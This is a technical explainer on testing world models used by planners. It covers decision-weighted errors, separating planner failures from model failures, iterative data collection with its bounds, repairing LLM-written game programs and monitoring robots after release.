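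On the object task, success was more closely related to controllability than to visual quality. The researchers scored visual quality with two automatic predictors of human preferences, and controllability by how closely the generated images matched what the agent actually saw after the same actions. The agent identified 50.3% of objects without a world model and 58.3% with Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. It identified 61.0% with SVD, which has only 1.5 billion parameters but had received extra training on recorded actions and their results. Extra training wasn't essential, since the best result (64.8%) came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator that had none.

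Controllability in this study is a kind of prediction accuracy, since it compares generated images with real ones. The results are therefore a reason not to judge a world model by how good its images look, but they don't show that accuracy is unimportant. They also provide little evidence about tasks that need precise physics. On the robot-arm task, the best video model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%, or four episodes out of 200.

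### Weighting errors by the decisions they change

In the example with three pushes, an error of 3 points on every push was harmless because it didn't change their order. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, make this idea precise for planners that choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost. They write the predicted cost of plan a as

c(a) = c_real(a) + ε(a),

where c_real(a) is the cost of the state the plan really reaches and ε(a) is the prediction error. An error that is the same for every plan changes no choice, so only the part that varies between plans matters. If σ is the scale of that part and the planner chooses among N plans, the plan it picks is worse than the best available one by at most

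2σ·√(2 ln N)

on average. This is about 6.8σ for 300 plans and 8.5σ for 9,000. The proof assumes that the plans are fixed in advance and that the errors are independent of the real costs. The cross-entropy method breaks the first assumption because it chooses new plans using the model's earlier predictions.

A tester can measure how prediction errors affect decisions by carrying out several plans from the same state and checking whether the model's costs separate the successes from the failures. Jia and colleagues did this on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, and reported the probability that a random successful plan has a lower cost than a random failed one, where 0.5 is chance. The probability was 0.94 when they computed the cost from the image the robot actually reached, but 0.54 when they computed it from the predicted image. The cost function worked well on the real images, but prediction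 errors removed nearly all the information it needed.

This test needs a simulator, or a robot that can be reset to the same state many times. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, use a version that needs only recordings. They take the next five steps of an expert's actions, add 100 random alternatives, and count how many the model scores as better than the expert's. The expert's actions need not be the best ones, but a useful model should score them above nearly all the random ones.

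With one encoder, the model did this reliably for targets up to ten steps ahead. Making the predictor 81 times larger lowered its prediction error but did not extend this range. A tester who looked only at prediction error would have missed that the larger predictor was no better for choosing actions.

The result also depends on which alternatives the expert's actions are compared with. DINOv2 ranked first of five encoders when the alternatives were random actions, but fourth when they were slightly altered versions of the expert's actions. Planners usually end their search by comparing similar plans, so the altered actions are probably the more realistic test.

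If a tester cannot carry out the alternatives, they can give more weight to prediction errors in states close to a known good path. Lambert and colleagues weighted their training data this way, reducing the weight exponentially with distance from the best path. This helped when data were scarce, but models trained only on points very close to the path did worse because the controller sometimes strayed from it. A test with equally narrow weights would miss prediction errors in the states the controller reaches when it strays.

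### The error in the worst region

The army5x5a program without the material rule has an average error below 1%, but its error is 100% at the move limit when one side has more pieces. Reporting the highest error among a list of regions would reveal this failure.

The worst-region error is also useful when the estimate of the deployment distribution is wrong. Whatever the mix of regions, the overall error can't exceed the highest error in any one region, as long as the situations within each region stay similar to those tested.

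The number of tests needed grows with the number of regions. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate in one region is below 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, so 20 regions take about 6,000. With smaller samples, the worst region tends to look worse than it is. If a model has a true error rate of 2% in all 20 regions and the tester runs 50 tests in each, there is an 80% chance that at least one region will show an error rate of 6% or more. The tester should therefore run new tests in the worst region before rejecting a model because of it.

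This score can also reject a model for a harmless error, such as the tic-tac-toe program's lists of legal moves in finished games. It can miss a harmful error if the tester defines the regions too broadly. For example, if the tester lists only "the last ten moves before the limit", thousands of correct predictions can hide a wrong prediction of the final result.

### What task success costs and what it hides

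A tester who compares game results doesn't have to decide which errors matter. The tester runs the same planner on the candidate model and on the true dynamics, then compares the scores. Because the results are noisy, this takes many games. To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of 0.09 points per game at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs roughly 480 games with each model. For a loss of 0.01, it takes about 39,000. Draws reduce these numbers somewhat. The earlier comparison of queries needs only about 300 games to rule out a loss above 0.01, so full matches are mainly useful for a model that has failed that test.

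A planner can have a high success rate even with a poor model. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) carried out the action sequences that planners considered while using DINO-WM and another published latent model. In PointMaze, a navigation task, planning succeeded in 91% of episodes, yet the plan with the best score at the end of a search was no more likely to succeed than a random candidate. The remaining candidates may be so similar by then that the choice among them doesn't matter. Zhang and Li credit the high success rate partly to a wide search and to replanning, which lets the planner correct its mistakes. With a smaller search budget or less frequent replanning, the same model might do much worse.

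### When the planner is at fault

A task can also fail because of the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (November 2026) tested this by changing only how the planner samples actions. DINO-WM and the two other models in the study take actions as input in blocks of five. The standard planner draws the five actions independently, so their differences mostly cancel out and the block's average action varies little. These block averages account for only a fifth of the variation in the planner's sampled actions, but 79% of the variation in the Push-T training data. The new planner draws one action and repeats it five times.

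A new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes, using the same models, cost functions and number of simulated plans. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable with the same models, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. On Wall, where an agent has to get through a door, the new planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing DINO-WM's predictor with a newer one removed two.

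The other 61 failures are not necessarily the models' fault, because an even better planner might avoid some of them.

The paper counts any failure that another planner could avoid with the same model as a search error, which can understate the model's role in failures. When the researchers repeated actions in a planner that carries out its single best-scoring sample, Push-T success fell from 52 to 34 out of 96. In 24 of these episodes that they examined more closely, over a third of the planned five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, and the typical cost was 0.132 predicted and 0.535 real. These failures count as search error because another planner avoids such plans, but a model that predicted them correctly would also have prevented the failures.

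The planner may also score its plans at the wrong step. Under model-predictive control, a planner typically carries out only the first K of its H planned steps. Vesessook and Yang point out in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data* (presented at ICML 2026) that the usual score uses the predicted state after H steps, even though the controller never directly carries out the full H-step plan. Scoring the predicted state after K steps instead fixed the problem on Push-T and on a two-room task. A tester who had seen only the original results could have blamed the world model.

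On a harder version where the direct route to the goal is misleading, even the best single score led to success in only 26.5% of attempts. Adding intermediate waypoints and a separate controller to reach them raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%. Vesessook and Yang recommend that papers report how often the planner replans and at which step it scores a plan, along with model quality.

Alrasheed and colleagues found a related problem even with perfect predictions. They let the planner use the real simulator and look five steps ahead. It succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away but only 41% when it was 20 steps away, because no five-step plan could reach the target and the planner had to guess which partial plan was best. With the learned model, the planner succeeded 40% of the time at 20 steps. The model looks poor if judged only by that success rate and nearly perfect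 if judged only by the one-point difference from the simulator. A tester should report both figures, since a small difference is weak evidence that the model is good when the planner often fails even with the real simulator.

### Two models and two planners

To separate the model's effect on task performance from the planner's, a tester can run both the learned model and the true dynamics with a weak planner and a strong one. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) ran three of these four combinations in *IMWM* on two tasks, moving through a doorway and moving a cube with a robot arm. Each figure is the success rate over 600 episodes.

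| | Ordinary planner | Better-guided planner |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | Doorway 87.7%, cube 66.2% | Doorway 99.2%, cube 94.7% |
| True dynamics | Doorway 85.5%, cube 76.8% | Not run |

With the ordinary planner, replacing the learned model with the true dynamics added 10.6 percentage points on the cube task and nothing on the doorway task. Keeping the learned model and improving the planner added 28.5 points on the cube task and 11.5 on the doorway task. The result for the better planner with the true dynamics is missing, but it can't exceed 100%, so the true dynamics could add at most 5.3 points to the better planner's score on the cube task and 0.8 on the doorway task. Improving this model further would therefore be of little use for these tasks.

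Gao and colleagues also checked the candidate plans recorded when the ordinary planner failed with the true dynamics. In 86 of 87 doorway failures and 127 of 139 cube failures, none of the recorded candidates would have reached the goal. However, the better planner started its search from recorded demonstrations and sometimes added a learned term to its cost function, so its advantage comes partly from extra information and not just from more efficient search.

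Running all four combinations matters when the model's fault affects only one of the planners. In the earlier cart example, the missing wall made no difference to a weak planner, but a stronger one lost essentially all the available reward because of it. The faulty model would have passed a test that used only the weak planner.

If the true dynamics are not available for planning, a known solution to the task can still help identify why the planner failed. Jia and colleagues use the model to predict the solution's cost and compare it with the predicted costs of the plans the planner tried. If the solution has the lowest predicted cost, the search failed, because the planner would have chosen the solution had it found it. If one of the planner's plans has a predicted cost at least as low, the model and its cost function failed to rank the solution first.

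On Push-T, the search caused 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures and 23 of a similar model's 28. On Meta-World, the known solution never had the lowest cost. The diagnosis applies only to the tasks tested, because doubling the distance to the goal on Push-T turned half of DINO-WM's failures into scoring failures. A search failure also doesn't mean that a longer search will help.

### Testing without a planner

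Another option is to replace the planner with a fixed policy. Reka's *WorldModelGym* first measures how well a trained policy performs when it sees real images of the environment. It then runs the policy again on images predicted by the world model, while the policy's actions still take effect in the real environment. The score is the second result divided by the first, so a model that leaves performance unchanged scores 1. This method needs one prediction per step, whereas Reka estimates that planning needs about 10,000 simulated plans per step.

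Scoring a model on its predictions keeps a bad planner from lowering the model's score, but it tests only the actions the policy takes. In a predictable environment, even a model that ignores its input action, like the one in the *AnyGoal* proof, could score 1.

A learned model can still work well for comparing policies. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) ran robot policies in a learned video model and on real robots, in tasks such as packing boxes and routing rope. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated. The policies did not search the model for promising plans, so they were less likely than a planner to exploit the model's errors. Good results in comparing policies are therefore only weak evidence that the same model is fit for planning.

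### A test for every component the planner calls

In games with hidden information, the planner also relies on the inference function. A typical planner draws several possible situations from the function's list, searches each as if nothing were hidden, and combines the results to choose a move. If the list is wrong, the planner plans for the wrong situations, however thorough its search.

In Aguilar Martín's earlier example of masked tic-tac-toe, where the centre square is hidden, the language model wrote the faulty program because the rules it was given were incomplete. When given the full rules, it wrote a program that passed every test.

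| Test | Full rules | Hidden square not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 100% | 100% |
| What each player sees | 100% | 2% |
| List of possible hidden states | 100% | 18% |

A transition records the full state, the action and the next full state, but not what each player can see. Ordinary and masked tic-tac-toe therefore produce the same transitions.

The same thing happened in a shorter version of Beacon when the instructions left out how a player's moves reveal their hidden type. The resulting program got every tested transition right but every list of hidden states wrong. This result comes from a single program, and the language model couldn't write a working version even from the full rules. The masked tic-tac-toe figures measure how often the functions are wrong, not how much the errors affect play. But the original Beacon experiment showed that an error in the inference function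 alone can be enough to lose every game.

A tester can read the planner's code to list the functions it calls, then give each function its own test and pass mark. Averaging the results would bring back the original problem, because a perfect score on transitions could make up for a failing score on inference.

| Component | What the planner uses it for | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | Listing the actions to consider | Compare complete lists in unfinished games, since a missing move may never come up in play |
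| Next state | Simulating each action | Compare transitions from the planner's queries |
| End of game and final scores | Valuing a line of play | Test finished games separately from ordinary moves |
| Each player's view | Working out what a player knows | Compare both players' views of the same position |
| Inference of hidden states | Choosing which situations to search | Compare complete lists for the same history of observations |
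| Cost function of a latent model | Ranking plans | Apply it to real end states and check that successes cost less than failures |

Crashes need to be counted separately from wrong answers because they may have a different cause. In Aguilar Martín's early runs, the inference functions kept crashing in three games, even when the language model had the full rules. They crashed because the instructions told the language model to name an input "observation", which was already the name of a function in the program. The crashes stopped after Aguilar Martín renamed the input and added a warning.

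## Repairing the model and testing again

A failed deployment test gives the developer a list of situations the model gets wrong. The obvious repair is to add those situations to the training data, or to the examples in a language model's prompt, and rebuild the model. The repaired model needs a new test, partly because the planner will use it to go to different places. In the earlier cart example, adding the missing wall makes the planner send the cart left instead of right, so a second fault in how the model represents the left side of the track may matter only after the repair.

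The old test has lost most of its value as evidence because the developer used it to repair the model. Its situations are still worth keeping as regression tests, which catch an old fault if a later change brings it back.

### Collecting data where the planner goes

Control engineers have long repaired models by trying out a controller and collecting more data where it does badly. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this practice into an algorithm with a guarantee. It extends DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an earlier method for imitating an expert. The algorithm needs an exploration distribution, which is a source of states and actions that doesn't depend on the current model. Recordings of an expert would do, as would points near a path the system should follow. The steps are:

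1. Fit a first model and plan with it to get a policy.
2. Collect a batch of real transitions. About half start from states and actions in the exploration distribution, and the rest come from running the current policy.
3. Add the batch to all the data collected so far.
4. Fit a new model to the whole data set and plan with it to get the next policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy with the lowest real cost.

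The policy's own runs expose places where the model is too optimistic. Exploration data can correct the model where it is too pessimistic, as in the earlier example of the imaginary wall across a corridor. Ross and Bagnell use equal amounts of each because a model trained mostly on the policy's runs could fit a small amount of exploration data poorly.

### Which mismatch disappears

The simpler alternative is a single batch: collect data from the exploration distribution once, fit a model and plan with it. Let J(π) be the real long-run cost of a policy π. Write π̂ for the policy this produces and π′ for any policy to compare it with. Ross and Bagnell prove that

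J(π̂) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + ½·[c(π̂) + c(π′)]·H·ε.

Here ε_plan is how much worse π̂ is than π′ according to the model. It is at most zero if the planner finds the model's best policy. ε is the model's average prediction error on the exploration distribution, and H is a constant that grows with how far ahead costs count. The mismatch c(π) is the largest ratio of how often π visits any state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the exploration distribution.

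If exploration covers what a good policy does, c(π′) is small. But the developer can't know c(π̂) before fitting the model, and it tends to be large because planners favour regions where the model underestimates costs. The bound holds with equality in some cases, so the problem isn't a result of a loose proof.

With repeated rounds, the best policy found satisfies

J(best) ≤ J(π′) + ε_plan + c(π′)·H·(ε_class + ε_regret),

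where ε_plan is now an average over the rounds. The term c(π̂) has gone. Half of each new batch comes from the states the current policy visits, so a large error there appears directly in the data and no ratio has to multiply it. The term c(π′) remains, because no number of rounds lets the method compete with a policy that spends its time where exploration never goes. If c(π̂) is 300 and c(π′) is 2, the factor in front of H falls from 151 to 2. The prediction error itself may be higher, however, since the collected data now include the difficult states that the planner seeks out.

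The two new error terms are defined relative to the model class, which is the set of models the developer is willing to consider, such as all linear models. ε_class is the lowest average error that any single model in the class achieves on all the collected data. ε_regret is how much higher the fitted models' average error is than ε_class, when each model is scored on the batch collected after it was fitted. The theorem assumes a fitting method for which ε_regret shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. Unlike earlier guarantees, it does not require the class to contain the true system, but the bound is only useful if some model in the class predicts the collected data well.

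H makes the bound too loose to serve as an acceptance test. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and each counts 1% less than the one before. The highest possible total cost is then 100, but H is 9,900. For the bound to guarantee a loss below 1 when c(π′) is 2, the average prediction error would have to be about 0.00005. The result is more useful for deciding what to do next. If the planner works, either one of the policies is good or no model in the class fits the collected data. In the second case, the developer needs a different kind of model.

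### The helicopter experiments

Ross and Bagnell tested the algorithm on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and four controls. They fitted linear models, which can't match a helicopter exactly. One task was to hover under random forces, with or without a delay that the current state couldn't capture. They tried three exploration distributions: points near the desired path, flights by an expert controller, and flights by the same controller with added noise. Each method received 100 new transitions per round, for 50 rounds without the delay and 100 rounds with it. They averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

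Repeated rounds beat a single batch of the same size with all three exploration distributions, and always led to a good controller in the end. The single batch did well with only one distribution in each setting, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to choose. Repeated rounds even produced a better controller than the expert, whose model was accurate only near the hover position.

An older version of the method, which used expert flights only in the first round, improved for a while and then levelled off. This supports collecting exploration data in every round. The results were similar on a harder manoeuvre, in which the helicopter flies four circles with its nose pointing at the centre. These tests all took place in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. On a real helicopter, running each round's flawed policy could be the most expensive part of the method.

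### Correcting plans in a simulator

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, published in December 2025, applies the same idea to DINO-WM. The researchers took the start and end of a recorded trajectory and used a gradient-based planner to find actions that would lead from one to the other. They ran those actions in the simulator, recorded where they led, and trained the model further on the corrected trajectories. The table gives success rates before and after this further training. Adam is a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes.

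| Task | Planner | With replanning: before | After | Single plan: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Gradient descent | 56% | 50% | 38% | 34% |
| Push-T | Adam | 76% | 76% | 54% | 52% |
| Push-T | Cross-entropy | 92% | 92% | 78% | 90% |
| PointMaze | Gradient descent | 42% | 54% | 12% | 20% |
| PointMaze | Adam | 68% | 88% | 24% | 14% |
| PointMaze | Cross-entropy | 90% | 96% | 90% | 62% |
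| Wall | Gradient descent | 12% | 38% | 2% | 16% |
| Wall | Adam | 80% | 80% | 10% | 18% |
| Wall | Cross-entropy | 82% | 90% | 32% | 54% |

(The 32% is the researchers' own measurement. The original DINO-WM paper reported 74%, which would turn that gain into a loss.)

With replanning, success rose in five of nine cases and fell in one. With a single plan, it rose in five and fell in four. Every rate is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 test problems per case, so differences of a few points could be chance. The fall from 90% to 62% is too large to be chance. It happened with the cross-entropy method, although the corrected plans had come from a gradient-based planner. A model repaired for one planner therefore needs a new test before another planner uses it.

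Retesting with prediction error alone can miss that a repair has not improved planning, as happened on Push-T. Before the repair, the model predicted planned trajectories less accurately than expert ones. Afterwards it predicted the planned ones more accurately, as intended, but gradient-based planning succeeded no more often than before.

The same paper describes a second repair that needs no simulator. It alters the recorded states and actions slightly, in whichever direction most increases the model's error, and trains the model to predict the recorded next state anyway. With Adam and replanning, this raised success to 92% on Push-T and 94% on the other two tasks, higher than with the corrected plans. These examples don't show what the altered actions would really do, so the gain probably comes from making the model's predictions change more smoothly, which helps a planner that follows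 gradients. Avoiding the simulator also saves time, since simulating 25 steps took 0.7 to 4.5 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the world model.

### Finetuning on failed attempts

In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) trained a neural network to improve plans using a frozen world model, then examined the network's failures on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. They found that the world model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the gripper after a grasp that had missed it. A better search can't fix this, because the model scores the missed grasp as a success.

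Sommer and Schilling ran the planner in the simulator for 3,600 episodes, mixed these equally with the original expert data, finetuned the world model on the mixture and retrained the planner. Success rose from 92.7% to 95.0% with LeWorldModel and from 85.3% to 93.3% with PLDM, on a task where a robot that does nothing succeeds 56% of the time. The gain with LeWorldModel amounts to only three or four of the 150 test problems, but retraining removed more than half of the failures with PLDM. False grasps became much rarer with LeWorldModel, though Sommer and Schilling report that the planner can still exploit errors in the model.

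A second round did not always help. The experiments used two rounds, with separate validation problems for choosing between them. The second round raised PLDM's score from 83.25% to 90.33%, but LeWorldModel's was essentially unchanged, going from 93.00% to 92.75%. This is consistent with the theory, whose guarantee applies to the best policy from all the rounds, not necessarily the last.

### Examples that did not teach the rule

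The same approach failed when the model was a program that lacked a rule. Aguilar Martín gave language models the rules of army5x5a without the material rule, then tried to repair the programs they wrote using examples of the missing rule. The table shows the main attempts, which used GPT-5.4-mini except where the larger GPT-5.4 is listed. The score is again against a planner with the true rules.

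| Repair | Examples of the rule | Accuracy on the test | Rule in the program? | Score per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | No | 0.28 |
| Add planned games once | About 2 | 99.96% | No | 0.28 |
| Add the program's own planned games, three rounds | 3 to 11 | 99.4–99.7% in two rounds, 0% in one | No | 0.28–0.42 |
| Add real positions | 54 | 95.9% | No | 0.35 |
| Add real positions, GPT-5.4 | 54 | 95.9% | No | 0.42 |
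| Add invented positions | 115 | 91.6% | No | 0.35 |
| Add invented positions, GPT-5.4 | 115 | 0.4% | No | 0.05 |
| State the rule, and add invented positions | 115 | 100% | Yes | 0.53 |

The test detected the missing rule, since accuracy fell below 100% as soon as the sample included examples of it. But neither model repaired its program by adding the rule, even with 54 real examples and 12 rounds of revision. When the instructions stated the rule, GPT-5.4-mini wrote it correctly in its first program.

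The scores come from one program per attempt and 30 or 40 games each, so the true value behind a score of 0.28 could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.43, and the differences among the failed repairs mean little. The stronger evidence is that the rule was missing from the code every time. The invented positions could not arise in real play, and trying to fit them broke parts of GPT-5.4's program that had been correct. Repair examples should therefore come from real or simulated play.

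In a larger experiment, Aguilar Martín generated 120 programs from samples of 40, 120 or 200 games, with new games for each revision. None of the programs contained the rule. But the prompt showed only the first 30 transitions, which can't include move 100, and the error messages were cut off before they gave the correct result. The earlier repairs may have had the same problem.

Aguilar Martín then corrected the messages so that they showed the expected result beside the program's own, and generated 12 more programs, six with each model. All 12 still lacked the material rule. Nine of them got only that rule's transitions wrong and stalled at about 99.9%. These failures are strong evidence against relying on this kind of repair, but they are compatible with a success rate of up to 22%.

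### What is proved and what was only observed

Aguilar Martín proves that no learner can discover the rule from a sample in which no game triggers it, so this limit would also apply to a future model or a human programmer. Collecting games from the planner solves this part of the problem because planned games often trigger the rule.

Language models have ignored the rule even when the sample contained it, but this is only an observation, and it comes mainly from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Aguilar Martín also ran three attempts with Qwen3-Coder-30B and two with Claude Sonnet, and none produced the rule. In one of the Claude Sonnet attempts, the model identified the conflicting results but concluded that its draw at the move limit "already matched the specification".

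This remark suggests that the models followed the written rules rather than the data. The instructions described a complete game without a tiebreak, so the models had some reason to treat the conflicting records as mistakes. So the experiments don't show that these models are completely unable to infer rules from data.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they can. Its games have no written rules for the data to contradict. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a Python model of each game, checks it against what it has observed, and revises it. With GPT-5.4, one of the models that never found the material rule, the agent fully solved eight of the 25 public games and scored 41% on average. With GPT-5.5, it fully solved 15 and averaged 58%. A score of 100% means using actions as efficiently as the human baseline.

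Newer models do much better. *Schema* (2026) reports 99.2% for Claude Fable 5 when it writes and tests programs in this way, compared with 58.7% for the same model in its ordinary coding set-up. In the latest results from *Tycho*, every set-up averages at least 98.68%. One set-up repairs the program automatically whenever a prediction fails, so Claude models need fewer actions.

These agents choose their own experiments, so they can recheck a surprising result, whereas the models in the army5x5a experiments received a fixed set of records. The rules in ARC-AGI-3 may also be easier to find. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) notes that many of its mechanisms show up as local, visible changes, and recommends adding delayed effects to future tests. The material rule has no visible effect until move 100, and then depends on a count of pieces across the whole board. Success on ARC-AGI-3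 makes it plausible that a current model would find the material rule, but doesn't test this directly.

### Completing the specification

When somebody knows the true rules, the quickest repair is to write down the missing one, and a failed transition helps to find it. If the program predicts a draw at move 100 but the true game gives a win to the player with three pieces against two, a person can look up how the game ends at the move limit, add the rule to the instructions, and generate the program again. Adding more examples instead would take longer and, with the models in these experiments, probably fail.

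In Ross and Bagnell's bound, ε_class is zero here because a program with the right rule exists. The problem is ε_regret, because the language model keeps choosing a worse program than the one that fits the data. More rounds don't help if the fitting method doesn't improve with more data. A developer can check for this case by adding the suspected rule by hand. If the errors disappear, the kind of model was adequate and the fitting caused the errors.

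When nobody knows the rules, the developer can at least put the informative data in the language model's prompt. Dong and colleagues score recorded transitions before writing a program, favouring those where objects change or a game event occurs over repeated movement. This scoring would have avoided the flaw in the 120-program experiment, where the prompt could never include the end of a long game. Including the data doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.

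Specifications need their own check because a program can follow incorrect instructions perfectly. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* describes a check that accepts a program if it runs and respects the constraints the developer has declared. The check accepted every program from a weak language model with 3 billion parameters, although none was right in every branch. Only comparing the program with the true game, or with records of it, can reveal a rule that both the instructions and the constraints leave out.

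### Retesting and knowing when to stop

A new batch of data can serve as a test before it becomes training data. The developer freezes the current model, runs its planner, scores the model on the new transitions, and only then adds them to the data set. The score is fair only for that model, because the next one will have trained on those transitions. The last model therefore always needs one more batch that is never used for training. The batch should mix planned and other situations, as in the earlier acceptance tests, since a repair can damage predictions that used to be right.

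Choosing the best of several rounds also requires test data that shouldn't be reused for the final results. Sommer and Schilling trained their planners on 8,000 of 10,000 recorded episodes and took all their test problems from the other 2,000. They used four random draws of problems to choose between versions and three different draws for the results they reported. Reporting the scores they used to choose would have made lucky versions look better than they were.

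The developer should also decide beforehand how many attempts to allow and apply the earlier correction for repeated attempts. If up to five are planned, each attempt needs about 460 new error-free games to support a 1% limit, instead of 300.

The developer can then use the error on the collected data and the result of the fresh test to decide whether to continue:

| Error on all collected data | Fresh deployment test | What to do |
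|---|---|---|
| Low | Pass | Stop and release the model for the use tested |
| Low | Fail, with wrong predictions in new situations | Add the data and run another round |
| Low | Fail, although the predictions are accurate | Examine the planner and its cost function |
| High, but a hand-corrected model fits | Fail | State the missing rule or change the fitting method |
| High, and no model of this kind fits | Fail | Change the kind of model or give it more information |

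The helicopter with delayed controls is an example of the last row. A model whose input is only the current state can't represent the delay, however much data it is trained on, but one whose input also includes recent actions might. If the new system still fails after the planned rounds, the developer can keep the old one or restrict the new one to uses where it passes.

### Monitoring after release

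After release, the developer can compare a prediction with what happened each time the program takes a real action. For a game program, this takes almost no extra work, as long as something other than the program decides the official result. If the material rule decided a fifth of real games, 14 games would have a 95% chance of exposing a program without it. But real games test only the states that come up in them, so the developer should also repeat the reference-planner test occasionally.

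The developer also needs to monitor the mix of situations, and can decide in advance how far it may drift from the written specification before a new test is due. For example, a new test could be due once games reach the move limit twice as often as expected.

Robots can sometimes correct a failure while it is happening. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a monitor to a robot policy they could not retrain. They recorded 200 attempts at each task, labelled only as successes or failures, and trained a network to estimate from the current state how close the policy is to finishing. When the estimate shows that the robot has lost progress, a planner uses a small world model to search for a short correction, and then the policy resumes control. In the hardware experiment, each planning cycle took about a tenth of a second.

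The policy normally succeeds 98.0% of the time on ten simulated kitchen tasks. When Crosby and colleagues moved the arm's starting position and the objects, its success rate fell to 72.6%. Monitoring and correction raised it to 81.5%, over 300 trials per task. With a different policy on a real robot arm, success rose from 40% to 60%.

The monitor can detect that the robot is failing without identifying the cause, so it can catch faults in the policy that no test of a world model would find. But the corrections depend on the world model, and a wrong prediction could cause an attempt to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. Crosby and colleagues count these cases separately from the attempts that a correction rescued, and a developer should do the same. They trained the monitor on attempts with the same range of disturbances as the test. If conditions change beyond that range after release,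 the monitor also needs new data and a new test.
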